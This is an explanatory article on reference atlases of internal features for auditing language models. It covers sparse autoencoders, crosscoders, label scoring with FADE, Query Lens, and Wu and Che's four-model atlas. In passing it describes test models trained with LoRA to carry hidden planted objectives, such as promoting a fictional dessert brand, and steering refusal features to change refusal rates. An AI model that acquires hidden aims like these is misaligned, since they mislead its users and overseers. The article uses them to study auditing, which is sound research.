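# Reference Atlases of Internal Features for Auditing Language Models

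## What is a reference atlas, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A reference atlas is a catalogue of internal features found in language models, the large neural networks that produce text. Researchers label the features once, in models they have already studied, and then reuse the labels to interpret models that are new to them. A feature is roughly a pattern in the numbers inside a network that tends to stand for something a person can name, such as chess or phishing. The idea of an atlas comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings. Atlases are meant for auditing, which is examining a model for biases, safety failures or aims that it acquired in training and that don't show in its answers.

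*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) starts with a problem that auditors face. A new model might refuse requests about some groups more readily than about others, turn political questions towards public order, or insert a talking point that nobody asked for. The auditor needs to know whether nearly all models do this, only one family does, or only this model does. Wu and Che note that each diagnosis requires a different fix but don't spell out the fixes, which are fairly easy to infer. If nearly every model shows the behaviour, it probably comes from material they all learn from, such as public web text, so switching to a competitor's model gains little and someone has to change the data or filter the outputs. If the behaviour runs in one family, the likely source is a shared base model or data set, and the auditor should test the other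 models in the family too. If only this model shows it, the auditor should examine the model's own later training, where someone may have introduced the behaviour by mistake or on purpose.

An auditor can learn something about how models differ by giving them the same prompts. But two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and a behaviour will not appear if none of the prompts meet the conditions that trigger it. These limits are a reason to compare what happens inside the models, which requires additional tools.

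### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn reads the vector and adds its own result, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. In the five models that Wu and Che study, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the residual stream is 3,584 or 4,096 numbers wide. The values a network computes for a given input are called its activations.

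It is hard to understand a network by reading one neuron (a single computing unit) at a time, because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as each feature is active only rarely (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Under this hypothesis, a feature is a direction, meaning a fixed proportion in which many of the network's internal values rise and fall together, and each neuron takes part in many features.

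As a toy example with three numbers, let the direction for chess be (1, 2, 0) and the direction for French be (0, 1, 3). A French text that is mostly about chess might produce twice the chess direction plus the French direction, which is (2, 5, 3). The middle number responds to both chess and French, like the mixed neuron above. This example assumes that concepts combine by addition and that a stronger concept means a longer vector. Together, these two claims are called the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues report that its strong form, which says every concept behaves this way, is false for some models. Feature catalogues depend on the weaker claim that many concepts do, which has better support.

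A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to run the sum backwards: given (2, 5, 3), it should return "chess 2, French 1". It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a very long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder holds one vector per feature, the feature's decoder direction, and adds these vectors up in proportion to their strengths:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K

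Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, z₁ the strength of feature 1, d₁ its decoder direction, and K the size of the dictionary. (Many SAEs also add a constant.) Training pushes ĥ towards the original activation while allowing only a few non-zero strengths. The SAE learns the features without labels, and people or other language models work out afterwards what each one stands for. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

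*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a note labelled preliminary, introduced the crosscoder, which can cover two or more models where an SAE covers one. When it is used on two models, both process the same text, the crosscoder produces a single list of feature strengths, and each model has its own decoder that rebuilds its activations from that list. Feature 812 is therefore the same entry for both models. If its decoder direction is long in one model and close to zero in the other, this hints that only the first model uses it. Comparing the internals of two models in this way is called model diffing.

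### Measuring what a dictionary misses, and what a feature causes

No dictionary rebuilds activations exactly. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) sets the squared error of the reconstruction against the total variation in the activations:

FVU = ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖²

with h the original activation and h̄ the average one. Suppose that a single number in the residual stream takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four tokens, and the dictionary returns 3, 4, 6 and 7. The squared errors add up to 2. The squared distances from the average, 5, add up to 20. The FVU is 2/20, or 0.1. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one that always returned the average would score 1.

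KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions move when the reconstruction replaces its own activations. It is the sum, over every possible next token, of the token's original probability times the logarithm of the original probability divided by the new one. If the model gave "Paris" 0.8 and everything else 0.2, and the swap changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Identical predictions give 0.

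The two measures can disagree. In one of Wu and Che's atlases, the reconstruction of Qwen2.5-7B leaves more of the variance unexplained than that of OLMo-2-7B (an FVU of 0.53 against 0.38) but changes the predictions less (about 0.18 nats against 0.44). Wu and Che note that dimensions with unusually large values are the hardest to reconstruct, notably in Qwen. Even very large dictionaries lose information that the model uses to predict text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, running on the output of a dictionary with 16 million features, predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

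Neither number shows whether a feature affects the model's behavior. A feature that is active whenever a model refuses may only represent that the request was harmful, while something else causes the refusal. Researchers test this by intervening on the feature. Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution, which is its strength times its decoder direction, from the activation. For example, removing chess from (2, 5, 3) leaves (0, 1, 3). Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction, whether or not the feature was active. If refusals fall when the feature is removed and rise when its direction is added, the feature probably helps cause them. Wu and Che also want the effect to change steadily with the strength of the intervention and responses to unrelated prompts to remain intact, since a large enough change in almost any direction will disrupt a model.

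To test whether tools of this kind work, researchers also need models whose hidden behavior they already know. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to make such models with little compute. Ordinary fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples and may change all its weights. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which contains almost 17 million numbers, a rank-16 correction needs about 131,000. Wu and Che used LoRA to train odd aims into their test models, including promoting a dessert brand that does not exist.

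### Why starting over is expensive

With SAEs alone, every new model release means someone must again train a dictionary for each layer of interest, generate a description for each of its thousands of features, and check the descriptions. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) call this repeated work a "transparency tax" and claim that reusing a labelled catalogue reduces the resources needed to interpret a new model by one to two orders of magnitude.

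In Wu and Che's comparison, training a fresh SAE or crosscoder took 400 million tokens for each new target model. With their atlas, the same audit took a linear map fitted on 52,622 tokens and a small extra dictionary, trained on 360 transcripts, for what the atlas failed to capture. The atlas does reduce the work per target, but these figures somewhat overstate the reduction. They leave out the work of building the atlas, which is done once and took 150 million tokens run through four models. Those four models must also process the text used to connect each new target. The extra dictionary needed only 360 transcripts because the auditors already had prompts that brought out the planted behaviour; a general dictionary of what the atlas missed in Qwen took 2 million token positions. The extra dictionary's features also start without labels, so some labelling must be repeated for each target.

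Separate dictionaries also have no common numbering, and this would remain a problem even if training them took less compute. Entry 4,051 may stand for chess in one dictionary and French in another. The entries may not match one to one either, because a larger dictionary may split a smaller one's single "cats" feature into Siamese and Persian, an effect that Sharkey and colleagues discuss as feature splitting. An auditor who has a separate dictionary for each of five models and finds a suspicious feature in one therefore cannot look up whether the other four have it. A crosscoder solves this for the models it was trained on, but adding another model means training it again. Because numbering is not shared between separately trained atlases, Wu and Che never compare entry numbers between the two they trained.

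### From vision models to shared atlases

Researchers studying image classifiers encountered the comparison problem years earlier. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) fed a million photographs to a classifier called InceptionV1 and took one activation from each. They arranged the activations on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, divided the plane into a grid, and generated a picture for each cell of what its average activation represents. The map revealed a flaw in the classifier, which used the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's teeth and mouth. Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the classifier's answer to "great white shark". Ten patches of this kind, each tested on 1,000 images, changed the classification in about two in five cases. The maps were of little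 use for comparing networks, and Carter and colleagues wrote that atlases of two slightly different models "aren't comparable".

OpenAI followed with Microscope, a public collection of pictures showing what the neurons of well-known vision models respond to. InfoQ (2020) counted eight models at its release that April. OpenAI shared the pictures partly because visualising networks systematically can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors, and sharing the results saves others from repeating the work. Each neuron had an address, so if a researcher claimed that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars, anyone could look it up, but the address applied only to that model.

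The same was true of the first SAE catalogues for language models, such as the browsable list of features that *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) published for a one-layer transformer. Larger public catalogues for widely used open models followed. Reuse began with versions of the same network. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) took a dictionary trained on a model before fine-tuning and carried it over to the fine-tuned version to see which features had changed. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used crosscoders to follow features through successive snapshots of a model in training.

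Puri and colleagues used an atlas of one developer's model to find concepts in another developer's model. Their "Concept Atlas" is an existing, labelled SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They ran the same half a million text sequences through Gemma and an unlabelled model, then computed a mapping from one set of activations to the other. An auditor can then pick an entry by its label and look up where the other model represents it. Using the entry for chess terminology, they found a neuron in layer 3 of Llama 3.1 8B that responds to chess commentary.

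"Atlas" thus now refers to different things. Carter and colleagues' atlas, like Microscope and the ordinary SAE catalogue, describes the model it was made from. Puri and colleagues' atlas also comes from one model, Gemma, but serves as a dictionary for others. This kind of atlas needs no joint training, which Puri and colleagues consider too expensive, and any existing catalogue with good labels can serve as one. However, it has no entry for a concept that Gemma's SAE lacks, and an auditor who finds a Gemma feature in Llama does not learn from this how common the feature is among models in general.

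Wu and Che accept the drawbacks of joint training in order to address that last question. They train one dictionary of 65,536 features on a reference panel of four models at once, much as a crosscoder does with two, and then freeze it. Each entry records how strongly each panel model supports the feature, and a new model adds one more value to each entry. Whatever the panel's features cannot reconstruct in the new model goes into the extra dictionary, which lists candidates for what is unusual about that model.

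This comes closer to answering the auditor's question, though the panels built so far answer only part of it. Wu and Che drew their models from five lineages (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo) and held out Mistral from one atlas and Qwen from the other. Such a panel can show which of the target's features other developers' models share and which they lack. It would also need other models from the target's family to distinguish a family trait from a quirk of a single release, and the panel they used to audit Qwen had none.

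## What does a catalogue entry record, and can its label be trusted?

Auditors who look up a feature in an atlas rely mostly on its label, a short description written by a language model. In the atlas that Wu and Che used to audit Mistral, feature 60332 has the label "Phishing, tracking, rumor-spreading, and other deceptive or harmful requests". The entry also shows three snippets of text that strongly activate the feature: one about spreading a false rumour about a classmate, one about a phishing email to steal passwords, and one about secretly tracking a partner.

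The rest of the record consists of support strengths, one per model: 0.74 for OLMo-2, 0.59 for Llama, 0.49 for Mistral, 0.46 for Gemma and 0.13 for Qwen. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

support strength = log(length of this feature's decoder direction ÷ median length of the model's decoder directions)

With natural logarithms, OLMo-2's direction for this feature is about 2.1 times as long as its median one, and Qwen's is about 1.1 times as long. Qwen's low value probably has little to do with phishing. Feature 63438, which covers robots and futuristic technology, has almost the same values (0.73, 0.62, 0.51, 0.46 and 0.14, in the same order). Qwen's value is between 0.12 and 0.15 for all four features that Wu and Che print from this atlas, including one that responds to phrases like "allowed him to". An auditor should compare Qwen's value for phishing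 with its values for many other features before concluding that Qwen barely represents phishing.

Public catalogues usually record more than this. On Neuronpedia, an open-source site for browsing and steering the features of many models, a feature's page shows its top activating texts, the tokens it promotes, its activation density and a box for testing new text. Activation density, or frequency, is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and it offers a quick check on a label. Requests for phishing emails are rare in ordinary web text, so if feature 60332 were active on one token in fifty, its label would leave out most of what the feature responds to.

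The promoted tokens are those that become more likely when the feature's direction is added to the activations. For feature 60332, they might be the words of a scam email or the opening words of a refusal. The label fits both, but the difference would matter a great deal to an auditor.

Steering experiments show how features affect whole answers. The clearest examples come from the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models. In one, a Qwen3 model had slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked the features by how active they were on the faulty answer, found a Chinese-language feature (number 6159) high on the list, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. This is a single illustrated case, with no success rate over many prompts. Wu and Che steered groups of up to ten refusal-related features, which raised the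 refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. Wu and Che do not report the effect of steering feature 60332 alone.

### Public catalogues in late 2026

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. In an early experiment, the site collected explanations from the public and had language models score them. By November 2026 its search covered 50 million features and other vectors. Its models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.3 70B and include recent open models such as Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B, Olmo 3 32B and gpt-oss-20B. A listed model does not necessarily have an SAE, because the site also hosts other data. On 9 November, Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million single neurons from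 nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. Three of the five models in Wu and Che's study are on the site (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B), but their entries come from dictionaries other than the study's, so readers cannot look up feature 60332 there.

Two model developers have released large catalogues of their own. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 at five sizes: 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Besides SAEs, it provides transcoders, which are dictionaries that approximate part of a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. The catalogue includes versions for both the base and chat models, which matters for auditing because people mostly use the chat models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also mentions that the team has deprioritised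 fundamental research on tools like SAEs.

*Qwen-Scope* covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, from 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters, again at every layer. All except Qwen3.5-27B are base models. Each dictionary has 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 can be active on a token. Multiplying the dictionary sizes by the numbers of layers gives roughly 37 million features for this release.

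EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* automates the labelling because nobody can label that many features by hand. Label quality also affects what an auditor finds. One Neuronpedia search compares a query with the text of the labels, so a search for "phishing" can miss a phishing feature with a poor label. The site's other search runs a chosen text through the model and lists the features that respond. This does not depend on labels, but the auditor must already have a text that triggers the feature.

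### How a language model writes a label

Wu and Che follow a procedure that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. The model under study processes a large body of text, and the software saves the passages on which each feature is most active. A second language model, the explainer, receives these passages with the feature's activation on each token and proposes a short description of what the passages have in common.

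To score the description, a language model called the simulator receives it together with text that the explainer has not seen. The simulator predicts how active the feature will be on each token without access to the real activations, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Suppose the five words of "a phishing email to staff" activate the feature at 0, 8, 6, 0 and 1, and the simulator predicts 0, 9, 3, 0 and 0. The correlation is about 0.92, while random guesses would average about 0.

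*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulation takes a lot of computing and tends to favour broad descriptions. In detection, a simpler method, a language model reads whole passages and judges whether each fits the description, and researchers compare these judgements with the feature's activity. Both methods test only what activates the feature. In intervention scoring, researchers test the feature's effect by steering the model with it and checking whether the described concept appears more often in the model's output.

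### The four FADE scores

A label can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so Puri and colleagues combine them in FADE, which gives each label four scores.

Clarity measures whether someone who knows only the label could write text that activates the feature. A language model writes passages from the label, and FADE compares their activations with those of passages drawn at random from a natural data set. If p is the share of pairs in which the written passage activates the feature more than the random one,

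clarity = |2p − 1|

Suppose three written passages produce activations of 5, 4 and 0.5, and three random ones produce 0, 0.2 and 1. The written passage has the higher activation in eight of the nine pairs, which gives a clarity of 0.78.

Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural text. A language model rates passages 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the concept, and FADE discards the ambiguous 1s. Here p is the share of pairs in which the passage with the concept activates the feature more than the passage without it.

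FADE calculates purity from the same rated passages, but the score falls when the feature activates strongly on passages that don't express the concept. It sorts the passages from strongest to weakest activation and computes their average precision. If the first and third of four passages express the concept, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so the average is 0.83. If only the third and fourth do, the average of 1/3 and 2/4 is 0.42.

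Faithfulness measures the effect on output. Let R₀ be the share of continuations that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R the highest share that any steering strength achieves. Then

faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

with negative values counted as 0. If steering raises the share from 10% to 46%, faithfulness is 0.36/0.9, or 0.4.

The combination of scores can show what is wrong with a label. Puri and colleagues examined a feature that responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", as in "three wins under his belt", but was labelled "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural passages that activate the feature contain the word "belt". Clarity was low because a language model asked to write about belts does not use the idiom. Another feature responds strongly to the word "each" and to many unrelated words, which lowered clarity and purity.

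They also found that bad labels can get high simulation scores. In a sample of 1,000 features from Llama 3.1 8B, labelled by an earlier project, many had good simulation scores but low purity. The 10% of features with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Filtering a catalogue by simulation score alone can therefore leave bad labels in it. Good descriptions were also harder to produce for SAE features than for ordinary neurons, even though researchers adopted SAEs to get features that are easier to name.

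FADE also relies on language models, which make mistakes. GPT-4o mini, the usual rater in these experiments, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as not containing the concept, but on only 79% of those that GPT-4o rated as clearly expressing the concept.

### How many labels pass?

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) applied FADE to ordinary SAEs trained separately on four small base models. They generated labels from one million token positions and scored them on 200,000 others. They kept only labels with a clarity of at least 0.9, reasoning that the other scores mean little if the label does not identify the feature. The table shows the share of labels that passed and their average scores.

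| Model | Clarity of 0.9 or more | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 7.4% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 4.1% | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 10.2% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

More than 90% of labels failed for three of the models, and nearly 90% failed for Gemma. The threshold is high. For a feature that is more active on the described text, a clarity of 0.9 means that the written passage must activate the feature more strongly than the other passage in 95% of the pairs. A failure doesn't prove that the feature is meaningless. The label may be wrong, the writing model may have taken a nearly correct label too literally, as with "belt", or the feature may have no short description. The pass rate doesn't distinguish these cases, and Ognev and colleagues treat it as partly a product of their labelling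 procedure.

Even the labels that passed are unreliable in some respects. A purity around 0.4 means that many of the strongest activations fall on text unrelated to the label. On faithfulness, even the best steering strength moved the model only a third to two fifths of the way to always expressing the concept. Clarity scores don't reveal either problem, because they compare text written to fit the label with random text. A feature with three unrelated meanings can therefore pass if its label fits just one of them.

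The sample is small. Ognev and colleagues report testing 100 features, chosen to include frequent and rare ones. If they used about as many for each of the ordinary SAEs, the averages in the table rest on four to ten labels per model. The models are also much smaller than the ones people would normally audit, and a better explainer might produce better labels. These figures are a reason to check labels before relying on them, but they are not an error rate for other catalogues. Wu and Che print no scores beside their own labels.

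A clarity filter probably favours features that detect particular words, because it is easy to write text containing a word such as "should". That is one of the sample labels that Ognev and colleagues print for their shared dictionary, along with "possessive form" and "four-year term or similar duration". An auditor is usually looking for something more abstract, such as deception or flattery. Two different entries in the sample also share the label "word-initial uppercase fragment", which is too vague to tell them apart.

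### How labels mislead, and how researchers try to repair them

An explainer that receives only the top examples can miss what a feature responds to more weakly. Suppose feature 60332 activates at 40 on requests for phishing emails and at 4 on any mention of a password. Its top examples, and therefore its label, would be the same if it didn't respond to passwords at all. But ablating the feature would also change how the model handles ordinary questions about passwords. FADE reduces this problem by including passages with weaker activations in its tests.

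Ognev and colleagues add that browsing top activations favours frequent features tied to particular words, so they also searched for features starting from concepts. They took 13 families of concepts from earlier interpretability work and wrote eight matched pairs of texts for each. They accepted a feature only if it distinguished the pairs in all four models and the new text that activated it most strongly also expressed the concept. Most candidates failed, and the researchers discarded any that responded to a topic that often accompanies the concept rather than to the concept itself. Feature 60332 could have the same flaw, since its three snippets don't rule out that it responds to any talk of doing something to another person.

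Some features have several meanings. The label of feature 60332 lists three activities and adds "other deceptive or harmful requests". The three may be instances of one idea, such as wronging someone behind their back, or unrelated uses that share an entry. Puri and colleagues accept a label that lists unrelated meanings if it lists all of them. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language-model agents to explain neurons with more than one meaning. The first agent drafts broad explanations from passages that strongly activate the neuron. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) writes descriptions in a structured language instead of free prose, which may leave less room for catch-all phrases.

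A more basic problem is that a label written from activating texts describes the inputs that activate a feature but not the feature's effect on the model's output. One remedy is to describe a feature by the tokens it promotes, usually with a method called the logit lens. This method multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses at its last layer to turn activations into scores for each possible next token. The highest-scoring tokens form the description. The method takes little compute and needs no text, but for many features, especially in early layers, it returns fragments with no common theme.

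Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, attribute part of this to what happens between the feature and the output. Later layers read the feature's direction and add their own responses to it, which the logit lens ignores. Query Lens includes them:

token scores = Uᵀ (I + J_L) … (I + J_{l+1}) v

Here v is the feature's decoder direction at layer l, Uᵀ is the output matrix, L is the last layer, and J_k is layer k's response to a small change in its input activations. The identity matrix I passes the vector on unchanged. Setting every J_k to zero gives the logit lens. For example, in a residual stream of two numbers, the output matrix might map the first number to the score for "bank" and the second to the score for "password". If the feature adds (1, 0) and a single later layer responds by adding (0, 2), the logit lens gives "bank" 1 and "password" 0. Query Lens includes the later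 layer's response and gives "bank" 1 and "password" 2, so the feature's main effect is to promote "password".

A second version of Query Lens runs the calculation backwards from the SAE's encoder to the model's input, to find which tokens would activate the feature most. Lee and colleagues tested both versions on four small models, using dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope among others. To test the backward version, they measured what percentage of the tokens that most activate a feature in real sentences appear in a list of 25 predicted tokens. The backward version found 39% for GPT-2 Small and 14% to 22% for the other three models, while the corresponding logit lens found 8% for GPT-2 Small and less than 2% for the others.

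The gains on the output side were smaller. The researchers steered each feature after 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and noted the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. Query Lens listed 9% to 15% of them (two to four tokens), against 6% to 13% for the logit lens. For Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, the 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlap. Raising the feature to a fixed strength and recording which token scores change came close to Query Lens in some settings, though the best strength varied. Query Lens may score low partly because it assumes small changes, while steering often makes large ones.

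Query Lens made the lists more readable. GPT-5 nano rated how well each list fitted a single theme, and the average rating for Qwen3 1.7B rose from 5.1 to 7.0 out of 10. But the share of correctly predicted output tokens rose only from 8.3% to 9.4%, so a coherent list can still be a poor guide to what the feature does.

These repairs don't remove the need to test the features that an audit depends on. Wu and Che treat their labels as hypotheses and want auditors to check them with new examples, pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, and interventions. For feature 60332, an auditor could compare "secretly track my partner" with "track my parcel", and a request for a phishing email with a news report about one. If the feature also responds to the parcel request or the news report, the label is too narrow. The auditor would then have to steer with the feature in each model separately,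 because an effect found in Llama may be absent in Qwen.

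## How is an atlas built over several models, and how is a new model attached?

To train one dictionary on several models, Wu and Che need activations from the same place in the same text. Tokenizers split text differently, so one may keep "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Wu and Che therefore match tokens by the characters they cover and use only the positions they can match in every model.

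Ognev and colleagues describe such a procedure in more detail. Their program goes through all the models' tokens in parallel. Where the tokens differ, it extends the shortest stretch of text until all the stretches match, then takes each model's activation at the last token of its stretch. For "1989", this could be the token "1989" in one model and the final "9" in another, so both have processed the whole number. With four tokenizers and English web text, 93% of the matches involved one token per model, and the matched positions made up 91% to 93% of each model's tokens. The procedure got stuck in only nine of about 11,500 chunks of text, on Khmer, Hebrew and Lao words and on 17-digit numbers. These losses are too small to be a problem in English, but an auditor interested in a model's behaviour in Khmer should check how many positions are matched.

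### Training one dictionary on four models

Let h₁(x), …, h_k(x) be the activations of the k panel models at position x. As in a crosscoder, a single encoder E turns all of them into one code, a list of K feature strengths:

z(x) = E(h₁(x), …, h_k(x))

Multiplying the code by model i's decoder D_i, a matrix whose columns are that model's decoder directions, gives the reconstruction of its activation:

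ĥ_i(x) = D_i z(x)

Training adjusts the encoder and all the decoders together to make the sum of the models' FVUs as small as possible:

L = FVU(h₁, D₁z) + … + FVU(h_k, D_k z)

Each model's FVU is relative to the variation in its own activations, so the model with the largest activations doesn't dominate the sum. The sum also favours features that several models can use, because an entry that improves four reconstructions lowers the sum more than an entry that improves only one by the same amount.

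To keep the code sparse, Wu and Che use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest feature strengths across a batch of positions and sets the rest to zero. With an average of 100 features per position and a batch of 2,048 positions, it would keep the 204,800 largest strengths, so a position with a lot of content can use more than 100 features and a simple one fewer. Wu and Che recommend an average of 100 to 200 but don't state the number they used. The original crosscoder instead penalised the sum of the strengths, weighted by the lengths of the decoder directions. Wu and Che avoid this penalty because later analyses found that it can make features look specific to one model when they are not.

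They trained two atlases, so that each could be tested on a model left out of its training. Atlas A's panel is Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo-2 7B, with Mistral 7B held out. Atlas B's panel includes Mistral and holds out Qwen. All five are chat models. The text for training the atlases came from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The activations came from a single layer in each model, 60% of the way through the network, so the atlases don't cover features that exist only in earlier or later layers.

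The table shows how well the atlases reconstruct each model's activations. It gives the FVU and the rise in cross-entropy, in nats, when the reconstruction replaces the activations. Cross-entropy is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the actual next token. The values are averages over three training runs.

| Model | FVU, Atlas A | Cross-entropy rise, Atlas A | FVU, Atlas B | Cross-entropy rise, Atlas B |
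|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 (held out) | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.73 (held out) | 1.04 |

Both held-out models do worse than they do as panel members, but by very different amounts. Mistral's rise of 0.27 nats means that the geometric mean probability it gives to the correct next token falls to about 76% of its previous value. For Qwen, it falls to about 35%. The KL divergences also differ widely. Mistral's is 0.43 nats, about the same as the panel member OLMo-2's, while Qwen's rises from about 0.18 in the panel to 1.25 when held out.

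Some of Wu and Che's other figures don't fit this table. The training losses end at 0.60 for Atlas A and 0.75 for Atlas B, although the panel FVUs in the table add up to 1.64 and 1.45. The Mistral models with planted objectives attach to Atlas A with an FVU of 0.117, far below the 0.59 for ordinary Mistral. Different averaging may explain these gaps, since Wu and Che call the table's values "per-dimension", but they don't explain either one. Comparing FVUs within the table is therefore safer than comparing them across the paper.

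### Attaching a new model

To attach a target model, Wu and Che run the panel and the target on the same neutral text. The frozen encoder computes the code z from the panel's activations, as before. They then fit a decoder D_* that predicts the target's activation h_* from this code:

minimise FVU(h_*, D_* z)

Nothing else changes, so every feature keeps its number and label. The column d_{*,j} is the target's decoder direction for feature j. Its length, compared with the median length of the target's directions, gives the target's support strength a_{*,j} by the same formula as for the panel models. Sorting all the features by this value gives the target profile:

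P_* = the pairs (j, a_{*,j}), from the largest a_{*,j} to the smallest

An auditor can compare each entry in the profile with the panel models' support for the same feature.

The part of the target's activation that the atlas fails to predict is the residual:

r(x) = h_*(x) − D_* z(x)

Wu and Che train an ordinary SAE on these residuals, with its own encoder E_B and decoder D_B:

z_B = E_B(r), minimising FVU(r, D_B z_B)

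This second dictionary is much smaller than the atlas. It has 8,192 features, with 32 active per position, for the general audits of Mistral and Qwen, and 4,096 features, with 16 active per position, for the planted objectives. Wu and Che hold the attachment fixed while they train the second dictionary, so it can't replace what the atlas already represents.

### A worked example

Suppose the panel has two models, each with a residual stream of two numbers, and the atlas has three features.

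| Feature | Direction in model 1 | Direction in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| French | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Phishing | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

Both models process a phishing email aimed at chess players. Model 1's activation is (3, 1) and model 2's is (−1, 1). Model 1's activation alone is not enough to distinguish "chess 3, French 1" from "chess 2, phishing 1", since both add up to (3, 1). In model 2, the first combination would give (1, 3) and the second would give (−1, 1). Only the second matches model 2's activation, so the code is (2, 0, 1), which reconstructs both activations perfectly.

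Now an auditor attaches a target, also with two numbers, using three neutral texts that each activate one feature.

| Text | Code from the panel | Target's activation | Direction fitted for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| About chess | (2, 0, 0) | (4, 0) | Chess: (2, 0) |
| In French | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3) | French: (0, 1) |
| About phishing | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 1) | Phishing: (0, 0.5) |

The directions have lengths 2, 1 and 0.5, and the median is 1. The support strengths are therefore log 2 = 0.69 for chess, 0 for French and −0.69 for phishing, and the target profile lists them in this order.

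The auditor then gives the target the email to the chess players. The panel's code is (2, 0, 1), so the atlas predicts 2 × (2, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.5) = (4, 0.5). If the target's real activation is (4, 3.5), the residual is (0, 3). The residual dictionary could represent this with a new, unlabeled feature in the direction (0, 1) at strength 3.

But (0, 1) is also the target's direction for French. Perhaps the target is about to answer in French, while the panel models are not. The panel's code has a 0 for French at this position, so the atlas can't use its French entry, and the French feature ends up in the residual. A residual feature may therefore be one that the panel also has.

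### What follows from using the panel's code

The target's activations never enter the encoder, so when feature 60332 (phishing and other deceptive requests) is active on a prompt, the panel models represent the prompt that way, but the target may not. Wu and Che accept an active feature as evidence about the target only if the target has support for the feature, the feature matches the difference in behaviour under study, or intervening on the feature has an effect. Ablation has a related weakness. It subtracts the panel's strength times the target's direction, so if the target represents phishing three times as strongly as the panel does, two thirds of that representation will remain.

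The same fact complicates Wu and Che's explanation of the results for Qwen. They argue that because the atlas method can fit Qwen in Atlas A, the higher error in Atlas B measures how much of Qwen lies outside the panel. But leaving Qwen out of the panel could raise the error in two ways. The dictionary has no features learned from Qwen, and the code no longer depends on what Qwen is doing at each position.

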